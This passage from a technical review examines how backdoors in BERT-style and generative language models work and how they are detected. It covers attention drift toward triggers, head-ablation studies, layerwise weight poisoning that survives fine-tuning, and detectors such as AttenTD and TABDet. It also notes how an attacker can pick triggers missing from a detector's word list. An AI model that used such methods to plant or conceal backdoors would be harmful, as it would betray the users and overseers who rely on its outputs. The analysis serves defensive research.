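For any weight w and number of layers L, the total is 1 − (1 − w/2)ᴸ. At a weight of 0.05, an even share among 20 tokens, the total is only about 7% after three layers. The gap between 7% and 66% comes mainly from direct attention to the trigger and from what the residual connection preserves, and less from the indirect route through other tokens, at least over so few layers.

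A weight of 0.6 is high for an average over all the heads in a layer. The 2023 averages for the trigger over all heads were 0.125 in a backdoored BERT and 0.042 in a clean one. If the whole increase were in the last three layers, the average there would be about 0.37, and the trigger's share of [CLS] after those layers would be 46%. Assuming that the trigger attends only to itself also raises the result. If the trigger instead divides its attention as every other token does, with 0.6 on the trigger and 0.4 on the other tokens, the 66% falls to 52.5%.

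Rollout is a rough guide to what a model uses. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the prediction changed. In the final layer, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, against 0.29 for the raw attention weights. But on a smaller version of BERT fine-tuned for SST-2, rollout's correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was only 0.13, and raw attention's was 0.09. This result matters more here than the one for verbs because SST-2 is a sentiment task, and researchers measured the drift in sentiment classification.

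Attention rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward networks, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. They use rollout to describe how attention mixes tokens, and explicitly not as a causal explanation. A trigger share of 66%, like a large attention weight, may have no effect on the label.

They also measured how similar the tokens' mixtures become, using the Dobrushin coefficient. This is half the largest total difference between two rows of the rollout matrix, so it is 0 when every token contains the same mixture. In the illustration, if ordinary tokens divide their remaining weight evenly, the coefficient after three layers is 0.34 at a weight of 0.6 and 0.93 at a weight of 0.05. Mixing also increased with depth in models that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict a person's age from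 blood chemistry and similar data, so strong mixing alone does not indicate a backdoor. Detecting one would require checking which token dominates the mixture.

This mixing also makes the layer counts harder to interpret. An attention weight in layer 11 refers to a position, and the vector at that position already contains information from other words. A head in that layer that focuses on [SEP] may therefore pass on information from the trigger, while the vector at the trigger's own position has already been processed by ten earlier layers.

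### Late drift and early recognition

A one-word trigger has a different input vector from other words, so the information needed to identify it is available before the first layer. A trigger phrase needs at least one layer to combine its words. The model could form a distinct internal signal early and spread it only in the late layers, so late drift is compatible with both early and late recognition of the trigger.

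Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found evidence that GPT-2, a model that generates text, responds to a trigger in its early layers. They trained it to produce toxic language after a three-word trigger, then replaced the output of one component at a time with that component's average output on inputs without the trigger. They scored each version of the model by the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier gave its responses to the trigger. (They call this score the attack success rate, but it is not the share of successful attacks.) The unaltered 24-layer model scored 0.29. Replacing the feed-forward network in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the score to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the attention in any one of layers 2 to 8 left it between 0.23 and 0.29, and replacing components in layers 9 to 24 made no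 significant difference. Replacing either component in layer 1 made the text incoherent, so those results are weak evidence about the backdoor.

Lamparth and Reuel also trained tiny three-layer models on lists of positive, negative and neutral words. After the first layer, inputs containing the trigger formed a separate cluster, although the trigger was a positive word. Replacing any one of the three feed-forward networks removed the negative output completely. They conclude that the early feed-forward networks and the trigger's input vector matter most, and that the attention heads are necessary but can stay as they were in the clean model.

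The BERT studies would lead one to expect the opposite, but Lamparth and Reuel's experiments leave more room for attention than their conclusion suggests. If heads in several layers can move the trigger's signal to later words, replacing the attention in one layer will have little effect. In one of the tiny models, replacing the third layer's attention did reduce the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words from 0.35 to 0.08. The backdoor in the larger model was also weak, as they acknowledge, whereas the BERT classifiers gave the attacker's label almost every time. GPT-2 has no [CLS] token, and it continues a text rather than choosing between two labels. Their result makes early recognition in BERT plausible but does not demonstrate it.

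A study from the year before the drift finding suggests that the depth of the response depends on how the attacker trains the model. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, started from the observation that the usual training loss applies only to the output of the last layer. They argued that ordinary poisoning therefore changes mainly the upper layers, which are also the layers that a victim's later fine-tuning changes most. Their attack applies the classifier to the [CLS] vector of every layer and adds up the losses:

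L = Σᵢ [L_P(F(ĥᵢ), target label) + L_FT(F(hᵢ), true label)]

Here hᵢ and ĥᵢ are the [CLS] vectors after layer i for the clean and poisoned text, F is the shared classifier, and L_P and L_FT are the losses for poisoned and clean examples. So every layer, including the first, learns to produce the attacker's label when the trigger is present.

Li and colleagues replaced the trigger with an unfamiliar token and measured how far the vectors moved in four of the layers, to see where the trigger took effect. In a BERT poisoned with a variant of RIPPLES and then fine-tuned on clean data, the [CLS] vectors in the lower layers barely moved. After layerwise poisoning, they moved from the first layers on. Words can affect [CLS] only through attention, so some early heads in such a model must carry the trigger's signal. Li and colleagues didn't measure attention weights, and these heads need not be hijacking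 heads, because [CLS] is only one row of the attention matrix.

The backdoor planted in the early layers survived fine-tuning better than the others. When the victim fine-tuned on SST-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, above the usual range, the attack success rate was 56.5% for layerwise poisoning, 18.0% for the RIPPLES variant, 12.0% for BadNets and 8.9% for a clean model. At the ordinary rate of 0.00002, all three attacks worked. The survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) still gives early layers' resistance to fine-tuning as the reason for the method. The 2021 paper's evidence is indirect, though, because Li and colleagues compared vectors and predictions, not changes in the weights.

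The BERT models of 2022 also learned their backdoors from a loss at the output, so the drift in their late layers may reflect where this kind of training changes a model most rather than a general property of backdoors. If so, layerwise poisoning should shift some of the attention on the trigger to earlier layers, but the 2022 studies didn't test this.

To test directly when a model recognises its trigger, researchers could copy internal vectors between a clean run and a poisoned run, one layer and one token at a time, and record which copies change the label. Lamparth and Reuel tried a related procedure in their tiny models, inserting each component's output from a trigger-free input into a run with the trigger. The negative output almost disappeared whichever component they chose, probably because the insertion disrupted the model too much, and they judged the result inconclusive.

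## Whether the drifting heads cause the wrong label

In their 2022 NAACL study, Lyu and colleagues claimed that drift is the "main cause" of a backdoored model's wrong predictions. When they tested this by removing the drifting heads, the share of poisoned samples labeled correctly rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, so most of the attack survived. Neither this study nor the August 2022 preprint reports the effect of removing the same number of random heads, so even that gain may largely reflect general damage to the model.

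### Cutting a head out of the network

Researchers usually remove a head by setting all its attention weights to 0. The head then outputs nothing, but the skip connection still bypasses it. To block that route, Lyu and colleagues also set to 0 the part of the skip connection that joins the head's output. They intended this to test causation, not to defend the model.

The study doesn't define that part exactly. With the standard 12 heads, it is presumably one head's block of 64 entries out of the 768 in the incoming vector. But the block isn't specific to that head, because the output matrix in every layer spreads each head's result over all 768 entries. The block also holds information from the original word vectors and from every component of the earlier layers. Setting it to 0 deletes everything in that twelfth of each token's vector.

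If every head in a layer drifts, this procedure removes the layer's whole skip connection, and the layer's output no longer depends on the input. Some models may have come close to this in the last three layers. The label can therefore change after removal for reasons other than the lost attention. The August preprint by Lyu and colleagues describes a similarly broad removal, which set to 0 all the weights related to a head from the attention step to the end of the layer.

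### Most of the attack survives

Sentiment classification has two labels, so a poisoned sample that doesn't get the attacker's label gets the correct one. A gain in accuracy on poisoned samples therefore means an equal fall in ASR. The last row of the table shows the average ASR that the NAACL study reports for its models, minus this gain.

| | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
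| ASR before removal (%) | 96.8 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Gain from removing semantic heads (points) | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Gain from removing separator heads | 22.3 | 15.0 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| Gain from removing non-semantic heads | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Gain from removing all drifting heads | 30.8 | 23.2 | 32.0 | 21.7 |
| ASR after removing all drifting heads (%) | 66.0 | 76.8 | 67.0 | 78.3 |

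Removing the drifting heads undid between a fifth and a third of the trigger's effect. If these heads were a main cause of the wrong label, one would expect their removal to undo more than half.

Attention to the trigger may still be important despite this result. If the classifier uses only [CLS], the surviving attack must have gone through heads that failed the drift test, such as those with a moderate increase in weight that the 2023 averages imply. Also, if either of two heads is enough to produce the wrong label, removing only one leaves the label wrong. On SST-2, the gains from removing each type of head separately add up to 16.9 points, but removing all three types together gained 23.2, as expected if some heads could substitute for others. IMDB and Yelp show almost no such difference, and on Amazon the joint gain is smaller than the sum.

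Lyu and colleagues had expected semantic heads to matter most in a sentiment task, and suggested that removing separator heads helped most because there are more of them. The larger number of separator heads explains only part of the difference. On IMDB, the gain per removed head was about 1.6 points for separator heads, 0.9 for non-semantic heads and 0.4 for semantic heads. Separator heads also had the largest gain per head on SST-2 and Yelp, though not on Amazon.

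These results also do not match the attribution scores from the same study. On SST-2, semantic and separator heads had nearly the same attribution for attention to the trigger (0.12 and 0.13), but removing the semantic heads gained 0.1 points while removing the separator heads gained 15.0. High attribution is a poor guide to the effect of intervening on a head. *LLM Forensics* (2026) makes the same distinction for a generative model that switches to French after a trigger. A feature in a late layer can have high attribution because it helps produce the French output, even though changing it does not control the backdoor.

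Separator heads may also appear important partly because their importance was measured by removing them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied the generative Pythia models and found that many of the heads with the largest effect under removal were attention sinks, in which every token attends to the first token. It excluded these sinks to focus on heads with interpretable behaviour. Separator heads resemble sinks on ordinary text, so although the ones that Lyu and colleagues removed did shift their attention to the trigger, a large effect from removing them need not come from that shift.

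Removing the drifting heads one layer at a time had the strongest effect in the last three layers. Lyu and colleagues did not find this surprising, because most of the drifting heads are there. The experiment therefore removed more heads from those layers than from the others, so it can't establish that a late head matters more than an early one.

### Damage to ordinary predictions

The NAACL study doesn't report how the models performed on clean text after heads were removed, but the preprint reports performance on clean data after the removal of hijacking heads, for both the text and the image classifiers.

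| Percentage points lost after removal | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 27.2 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 55.4 | 68.2 |
| Clean accuracy | 20.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Removing the drifting heads from the text models harmed ordinary predictions almost as much as it harmed the backdoor. On IMDB, clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to about 70%, where random guessing would give 50%.

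We can roughly estimate how much of the fall in ASR such damage could explain. Suppose that removal turns a share q of all predictions into coin flips and leaves the rest unchanged. Clean accuracy a then falls by q(a − 0.5), and the ASR s falls by q(s − 0.5). On IMDB, clean accuracy fell by 0.202 and a − 0.5 is 0.403, so q is 0.50. The ASR should then fall by 0.50 × 0.468, or 23.4 points. It fell by 27.2, which leaves fewer than 4 points for any specific effect on the backdoor. By the same calculation, such damage could explain 20.3 of the 27.3 points on Yelp and 25.2 of the 27.8 on SST-2.

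The estimate assumes that the damage is random, but a damaged model might favour one label. If it favoured the attacker's label, the ASR would stay high even if removing the heads had weakened the backdoor, while a preference for the other label would lower the ASR even if those heads had nothing to do with the trigger. The averages also seem to include models with no hijacking heads, in which removal changed nothing. These made up a quarter of the backdoored SST-2 models, and excluding them raises the SST-2 losses to about 37 points of ASR and 29 points of clean accuracy without changing the ratio between the two.

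A suitable control would remove the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers of the same model. Matching the layers matters because removing heads near the output may do more harm than removing heads from earlier layers. If the random removal lowered the ASR by much less, the hijacking heads would have a specific role. Without this comparison, the gains in the NAACL study are equally hard to interpret, because random guessing would have raised accuracy on poisoned samples to 50%, more than any of the removals achieved.

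The loss of clean accuracy is surprising if many of these heads are separator heads, because removing a head that attends to [SEP] as a "no-op" should do little harm on clean text. Deleting the skip connection may have caused much of the loss.

The results from image models are much better evidence that a backdoor can work through hijacking heads. Removing an average of about 22 heads from a digit classifier lowered the ASR by 55 points and clean accuracy by only 3.5. If removal had only turned some predictions into random guesses among the ten classes, the ASR would also have fallen by about 3.5 points. Lyu and colleagues suggest that language models tolerate head removal less well than vision models because they have less redundancy, but they did not test this.

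### Similarity between clean and poisoned representations

The preprint also examined whether hijacking heads change the model's internal vectors. For this Lyu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same samples. In its common linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is the vector for one clean sample, the same row of Y is the vector for its poisoned version, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Before the calculation, one subtracts each set's average vector from every vector in that set. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

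In the backdoored models, the CKA similarity between clean and poisoned samples was low, and it rose considerably after the researchers removed the hijacking heads. CKA centres the data, so it would stay at 1 if the trigger moved every sample by the same vector. The low value therefore means that the trigger changed the samples' positions relative to one another.

The published figure, however, shows image classifiers trained on digits, and the preprint has no such figure for BERT. A rise in CKA also does not prove that the removed heads caused the wrong label. Removing any component that responds strongly to the trigger could make poisoned vectors more like clean ones, even if the classifier never used the part of the vectors that changed.

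### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

The claim that drifting heads cause the wrong label is part of an older dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, on tasks that included sentiment classification. The attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the prediction. For many inputs, they also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that attention weights do not reveal why a model made its prediction.

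Jain and Wallace's test, applied to the trigger, would keep the model fixed, move a drifting head's attention elsewhere and check whether the attacker's label remains. The removal experiments of 2022 are a cruder version because they delete the head's whole output and part of the skip connection. Jain and Wallace also reported an exception that resembles a backdoor, where the trigger reliably indicates the attacker's label. In a model that predicted diabetes from hospital notes, changing the attention had a large effect on positive cases, probably because a few words indicate the diagnosis very reliably.

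In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights for each input separately, although a model learns its attention together with all its other parameters. They argued that a fairer test is to train a whole model that makes the same predictions with different attention. They managed this to some extent, but the attention of these models was less useful than ordinary learned attention when they supplied it to a simple classifier that processed each word in isolation. They also pointed out that another possible explanation does not make the first one wrong.

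Lyu and colleagues trained each of the 2022 classifiers separately, which comes close to the test that Wiegreffe and Pinter asked for. Most of the backdoored models showed drift although nothing in the training required it, so the drift is unlikely to be an arbitrary pattern. The SST-2 models without a hijacking head suggest that a backdoor doesn't need concentrated attention, but such attention may still be a cause of the wrong label in the models that have it. Lyu reports in the 2025 dissertation that the opposite intervention, forcing more attention onto the trigger, makes an attack more effective, which also suggests that attention plays a causal role.

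Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, addressed a different problem. What a head adds to token i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's part of the output matrix. The contribution of token j is therefore Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), and its size depends on the length of f(xⱼ) as well as on the attention weight, which is why [SEP] contributes less in BERT than its weight suggests.

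Accounting for vector length could change which heads appear important for the trigger. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.50 and the trigger 0.45 in every row, and their vectors have lengths of 1 and 10 (invented for illustration). The head fails the drift test because [SEP] has the largest weight, but the trigger's contribution, weight times length, is 4.5, while [SEP]'s is 0.5. Such heads could account for much of the attack that survived after the drifting heads were removed. A head that passes the test could also contribute little if its vector for the trigger is short. Neither of the 2022 studies measured these lengths, and even a long vector affects the label only if later layers respond to its direction.

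More recent work doesn't settle the dispute in general. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that methods based on attention weights identified the influential parts of a prompt accurately in some language models but very inaccurately in others, and that some heads are more useful for this than others. Whether drift causes the wrong label therefore has to be tested in the models where drift occurs.

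### Removing heads from generative models

Later researchers have intervened more precisely, but on models that generate text. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the output is a sequence of words instead of a label computed from [CLS]. The results therefore show what a causal test can reveal, but they don't establish what happens in BERT.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three backdoors in each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One changed the news label "World" to "Sports", one produced a fixed refusal, and one made the model comply with harmful requests. To find the responsible heads, they recorded each head's average output on poisoned inputs. They then inserted that average into runs on clean inputs, one head at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the backdoor's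 output. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes this score as the effect of ablating a head, but Yu and colleagues ablated heads only afterwards, to check the ranking. The score measures whether a head can push the model towards the backdoor's output, not whether the model needs that head, which is what ablation tests.

| ASR (%) by number of top-ranked heads removed | 0 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
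| Llama, changed label | 100.0 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama, harmful requests | 75.8 | 60.9 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen, changed label | 91.9 | 90.3 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen, harmful requests | 78.9 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

Yu and colleagues report that removing about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%, but this holds in two of the six rows. In the Qwen model with the fixed refusal, the ASR fell by about 9%. In the row most like BERT sentiment classification, Llama with a changed label, the heads were highly redundant. Removing eight did almost nothing, while removing sixteen stopped most of the attack.

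The table has no row for random heads, but Yu and colleagues used that control in a related experiment. They summed the average outputs of the 32 top-ranked heads and subtracted the sum from the model's internal vector at one layer. In Llama with the changed label, this reduced the ASR from 100% to 1.6%, while subtracting vectors built from random heads reduced it only to 92.3%. The outputs of the top-ranked heads therefore carry information specific to the backdoor. Yu and colleagues did not change the heads' attention weights, so this experiment is not evidence about those weights.

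A lower ASR can also be misleading. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, apparently from early 2026, repeats the removal experiment for the fixed refusal. With 32 heads removed, Llama produced the exact refusal for 65% of new poisoned inputs. But many of the other answers were slightly reworded refusals, and counting them raised the figure to about 99%. Removal also made both models answer ordinary requests worse, and in Qwen the decline began with the second head. The BERT experiments had the same problem of specificity, although here an automated judge rated the quality of the output. The author checked the judge by hand on 280 answers. The paper by Yu and colleagues has since appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, and its abstract still contains the claim of over 90%.

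*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) comes closer to testing attention itself. It made a head attend evenly to all available tokens instead of deleting it, so the head still passed on information but could no longer single out the trigger. Doing this to individual heads in the layers most important to the backdoor reduced the ASR by between 38.2% and 60.2%. One of the models tested was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trigger "Current year 2024". Yu and colleagues had found no change after removing one head from nearly the same combination of model and trigger. The two teams trained their backdoors separately and chose heads differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Making a head attend evenly also adds an unusual mixture of tokens to the model, which could itself disrupt the model.

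### Triggers that reuse language heads

The most carefully controlled of these studies, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), examines the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers deliberately included harmless backdoors in the pre-training data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

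Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. For each real trigger they made ten fake ones, also in Latin and with the same number of tokens. They ran the model on an English passage with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and computed

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, patched head) − log p(y | fake trigger)

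where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means that this head's output alone moves the model towards the new language. Because both runs use the same model and similar-looking triggers, the difference can't come from the odd Latin words or from other changes that poisoning made to the model.

They then looked for the heads that carry the output language when there is no trigger, by comparing passages in French or German with the same passages in English. For each model and language, they took the top ten heads from each search and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The models also used many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers,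 so the backdoor did not create these heads.

Lasnier and colleagues compared removing the shared heads with removing an equal number of random heads, a control missing from the BERT studies, and measured how much worse the model predicted the continuation. For German, removing the shared heads clearly did more damage. For French, the difference was close to zero in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it. A head can therefore carry a trigger's signal without being necessary for the result.

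The patching also showed that information about the trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, which agrees with the early response to triggers that Lamparth and Reuel found in GPT-2. The trigger heads, however, were mostly in the upper layers.

If BERT's triggers also reuse heads that the model needs for ordinary text, removing those heads would lower both the ASR and clean accuracy, as it did in the August preprint. The drop in clean accuracy could then occur even if those heads contribute to the backdoor. A sentiment trigger would most plausibly take over the semantic heads, which already focus on opinion words. But removing the semantic heads that drifted raised accuracy on poisoned samples by less than 3 points on every dataset, so any such reuse must involve other heads or depend on heads that can replace one another.

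## Detecting a backdoored model by its attention

In their 2022 NAACL study, Lyu and colleagues used attention drift to build a detector called AttenTD, which separated backdoored BERT sentiment classifiers from clean ones with 94% to 97% accuracy. However, AttenTD can only try words from a fixed list, and the triggers in that test came from the same collection of words. It did little better than chance on models with other triggers.

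The task is to decide whether a model has a backdoor before anyone uses it, rather than to flag single inputs that contain a trigger. The defender has the model and a few clean sentences, but neither the training data nor the trigger. Attention heads in a backdoored model behave normally on clean text, so the defender has to find the trigger or something similar enough to set off the same response.

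### How AttenTD searches for a trigger

AttenTD works in three steps:

1. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into 80 clean IMDB sentences cut to 16 tokens, and keeps the words that change the model's label for 90% of the sentences.
2. It combines the five words with the strongest effect into phrases, since a trigger of several words may not work one word at a time.
3. It inserts each surviving word or phrase again and looks for drifting heads. If it finds them, it classifies the model as backdoored.

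The strength of a word in the second step is

p = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model still gives sentence i its correct label. Five words yield only 80 ordered phrases of two or three different words, while the full list would yield about 30 million ordered pairs. The shortcut assumes that each word of a phrase trigger has some effect alone. Even so, the first step requires the model to classify almost 440,000 sentences.

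The 90% in the first step must refer to one class at a time, because a trigger that makes every review negative can change the labels of only the 40 positive sentences. (The published pseudocode is looser than the description, and keeps a word that changes even one label.)

The third step requires a smaller share of rows than the study's analysis of drift. For IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, more than 40% of a head's rows must have their largest weight on the candidate, in more than 15 sentences. That is more sentences than the analysis required for semantic and non-semantic heads, but fewer than for separator heads. For SST-2, the thresholds are more than 15% of rows and more than four sentences. Three rows are enough in a 16-token sentence, so up to five of its tokens could each meet the row threshold.

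### Why changing the label is not enough

In the August 2022 preprint, Lyu and colleagues note that many clean models also have candidates that pass the label check, so a word that changes most labels is not enough to prove a backdoor. They add that in clean BERTs these candidates are often phrases.

A recent experiment on another model suggests how this happens. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a clean version of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to classify IMDB reviews, then added single words to the reviews. When the word was "awful", the average gap between the probabilities of the correct and wrong labels was only 0.084 for positive reviews, or roughly 0.54 against 0.46. If one word can bring a clean classifier this close to switching labels, a few such words together could change most labels. AttenTD excludes openly positive and negative words, but step 2 joins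 the five most influential remaining words, which favours the same kind of effect.

The attention check is supposed to separate these cases, because a trained trigger usually draws attention from most of the tokens in some head, while a phrase that slowly shifts a clean model towards "negative" needn't. The label check is just as necessary for clean models that show the attention pattern, such as the 64% of clean digit classifiers with hijacking heads. The preprint's detector still had an accuracy of 0.97 on digits, so it wrongly flagged at most about 7% of the clean models. Nearly all the other clean models with hijacking heads must have gone unflagged because no pattern in the search reliably changed their labels.

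Neither 2022 study reports how accurate the label check would be without the attention check, so it is unknown how much attention contributes to the detectors' scores.

### Accuracy on the 2022 models

Lyu and colleagues tested AttenTD on the same 1,375 classifiers in which they had found the drift. About half were clean, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

| Accuracy | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
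|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| ULP | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Jacobian | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| T-Miner | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| AttenTD | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On Amazon, with 75 models, 0.97 corresponds to two mistakes. The best rival result is 0.73, but the rivals were weak. The first three methods come from research on images:

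- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that changes an image's label.
- ULP learns input patterns to which clean and backdoored models respond differently.
- The Jacobian method trains a classifier on how a model's outputs respond to small changes in random inputs.

All three work with inputs that can change gradually, like the brightness of a pixel, but text consists of separate tokens, and there is no word halfway between "cast" and "acting". T-Miner does work on text. It trains a generator to produce candidate triggers and then looks for outliers among them, but it was designed for older networks such as LSTMs. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that T-Miner's accuracy on large Transformers is below 0.6. None of the four had a list of likely trigger words, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of examining attention from the benefit of the list.

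The result did not depend on the design of the small classifier on top of BERT. On 450 IMDB models with three different designs, AttenTD's accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.97. The next-best detector in this test, the Jacobian method, reached 0.80 on one of the designs.

### AHTD, with and without training

The detector in the August preprint, AHTD, replaces drift with the simpler hijacking test, which ignores what a head did on the clean sentence. It also has a stricter label check. For N sentences with the same correct label, a candidate passes only if the model gives more than 90% of them the same wrong label and

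(1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ < 0.05

where pᵢ is again the probability of the correct label. The model must therefore be confident in its mistakes. This should exclude many of the words that merely push a clean model past the midpoint.

The unsupervised version flags a model if any surviving candidate produces a hijacking head. The supervised version gives a linear classifier several measurements, including the number of hijacking heads, the average attention to the candidate and the model's confidence in the wrong label. This classifier must be trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored, which a defender may not have. Lyu and colleagues trained it on 70% or 80% of their models and tested it on the rest, in five runs.

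On IMDB, Yelp and SST-2, the unsupervised version scored 0.97, 0.94 and 0.95, the same as AttenTD. The supervised version scored 0.98, 0.96 and 0.95. Each Yelp run had 60 test models, so the gain of 0.02 is about one model, and the extra training achieved very little.

The detector's accuracy of 0.95 on SST-2 is higher than the hijacking test should allow. Only 75% of the backdoored SST-2 models had a hijacking head when the real trigger was inserted, so a detector that always found the trigger and made no mistakes on clean models would have an accuracy of 0.875. Different thresholds are unlikely to explain the gap, because the preprint gives only one set for SST-2. The detector apparently classified some backdoored models correctly without identifying the trigger, probably by finding other words or phrases, such as a phrase that contained the trigger and drew more attention than the trigger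 alone.

In the preprint, Lyu and colleagues also varied the hijacking threshold α for the supervised detector on digit images. Accuracy stayed at 0.97 for every value from 0.3 to 0.9, which they present as robustness. It could also mean that the detector relied mostly on the label measurements, since raising α to 0.9 should disqualify many heads.

### The word list

The triggers in the 2022 test were not a fair sample of what an attacker might choose. Lyu and colleagues drew them from the Subjectivity Lexicon, a published list that marks words as positive, negative or neutral. AttenTD's 5,486 words come from the MPQA lexicons, which include the Subjectivity Lexicon. Lyu and colleagues don't report the exact overlap, but it must be large.

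The results for character triggers support the same conclusion. The trigger was a single character in 150 of the backdoored IMDB models. An accuracy of 0.97 on 900 models allows at most about 31 mistakes, so AttenTD must have flagged at least 119 of these 150. This would be very unlikely unless the search list also included these characters, or other entries happened to activate the same backdoors.

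The test therefore measured whether AttenTD can recognise a trigger when it encounters one. It provided almost no evidence about triggers outside the list, and an attacker who knows the list can choose a trigger that isn't on it.

In 2023, the same group, Lyu and colleagues, tested AttenTD on such triggers. They had developed Trojan Attention Loss (TAL), a training term that rewards chosen attention heads for attending to the trigger, and combined it with ten existing attacks. For each attack, they ran AttenTD on six clean and six backdoored BERT sentiment classifiers. Its accuracy was 0.50 for seven attacks and 0.67, or 8 of 12 models, for the other three. A detector that labeled every model clean would also score 0.50, and random guessing would get at least 8 of 12 right about 19% of the time.

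Heads trained with TAL should be easy to detect with an attention check, because they attend to the trigger more strongly than heads in an ordinary backdoored model. Lyu and colleagues attribute AttenTD's failure to detect them to its search, which cannot produce rare or complex triggers that are not in its list. This explanation fits the triggers, which included letter pairs such as "cf" and "mn", mathematical symbols, a whole sentence, a grammatical structure and a biblical style. AttenTD would never have inserted most of these, so its attention check could not measure how the heads responded to them.

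The label check also makes the grammatical and stylistic triggers harder to detect. Even with TAL, their attack success rates at this poisoning rate were between 44% and 74%, so a search that found the right pattern would have rejected it for changing fewer than 90% of the labels.

The experiment doesn't establish that TAL helps a backdoor evade AttenTD. The published results cover only models trained with TAL, and AttenTD would probably miss an ordinary "cf" backdoor too if its list lacked "cf". Lyu and colleagues suggested using attention to reconstruct the trigger instead of searching a list for it, but left this for future work.

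### The 2024 detector uses output scores

*Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the group's next detector, TABDet, which uses only the scores in the model's final layer instead of attention. The group chose these scores because attention weights and other internal signals differ between architectures and tasks, so a detector built on them needs new settings each time. TABDet also covers models that answer questions or find names in a text.

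The scores are logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives its labels. In the paper's example, the sentence is "Today is really a good day" and the trigger is "really". The clean model gives the correct label a score of −0.0001, which is a probability of 0.9999, while the backdoored model gives it a score of −5.94, which is a probability of 0.0026.

TABDet inserts each of 62,599 candidate phrases at the front and the rear of eight clean sentences, which makes about a million inputs per model. It summarises the distribution of the resulting scores, with extra detail at the extremes because only a few candidates are likely to resemble the trigger. A small neural network uses this summary to classify the model as clean or backdoored. Like supervised AHTD, TABDet needs labelled examples, in this case 210 models, 102 of them backdoored.

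The test used models from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection, so for once the group hadn't trained the models itself. The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 68 text classifiers in the test, the results were:

| Detector | Signal | AUC |
|---|---|---|
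| T-Miner | outliers among generated candidates | 0.50 |
| AttenTD | attention drift | 0.60 |
| PICCOLO | reconstructed trigger | 0.87 |
| TABDet, trained on text classifiers only | output scores | 0.92 |
| TABDet, trained on all three tasks | output scores | 0.98 |

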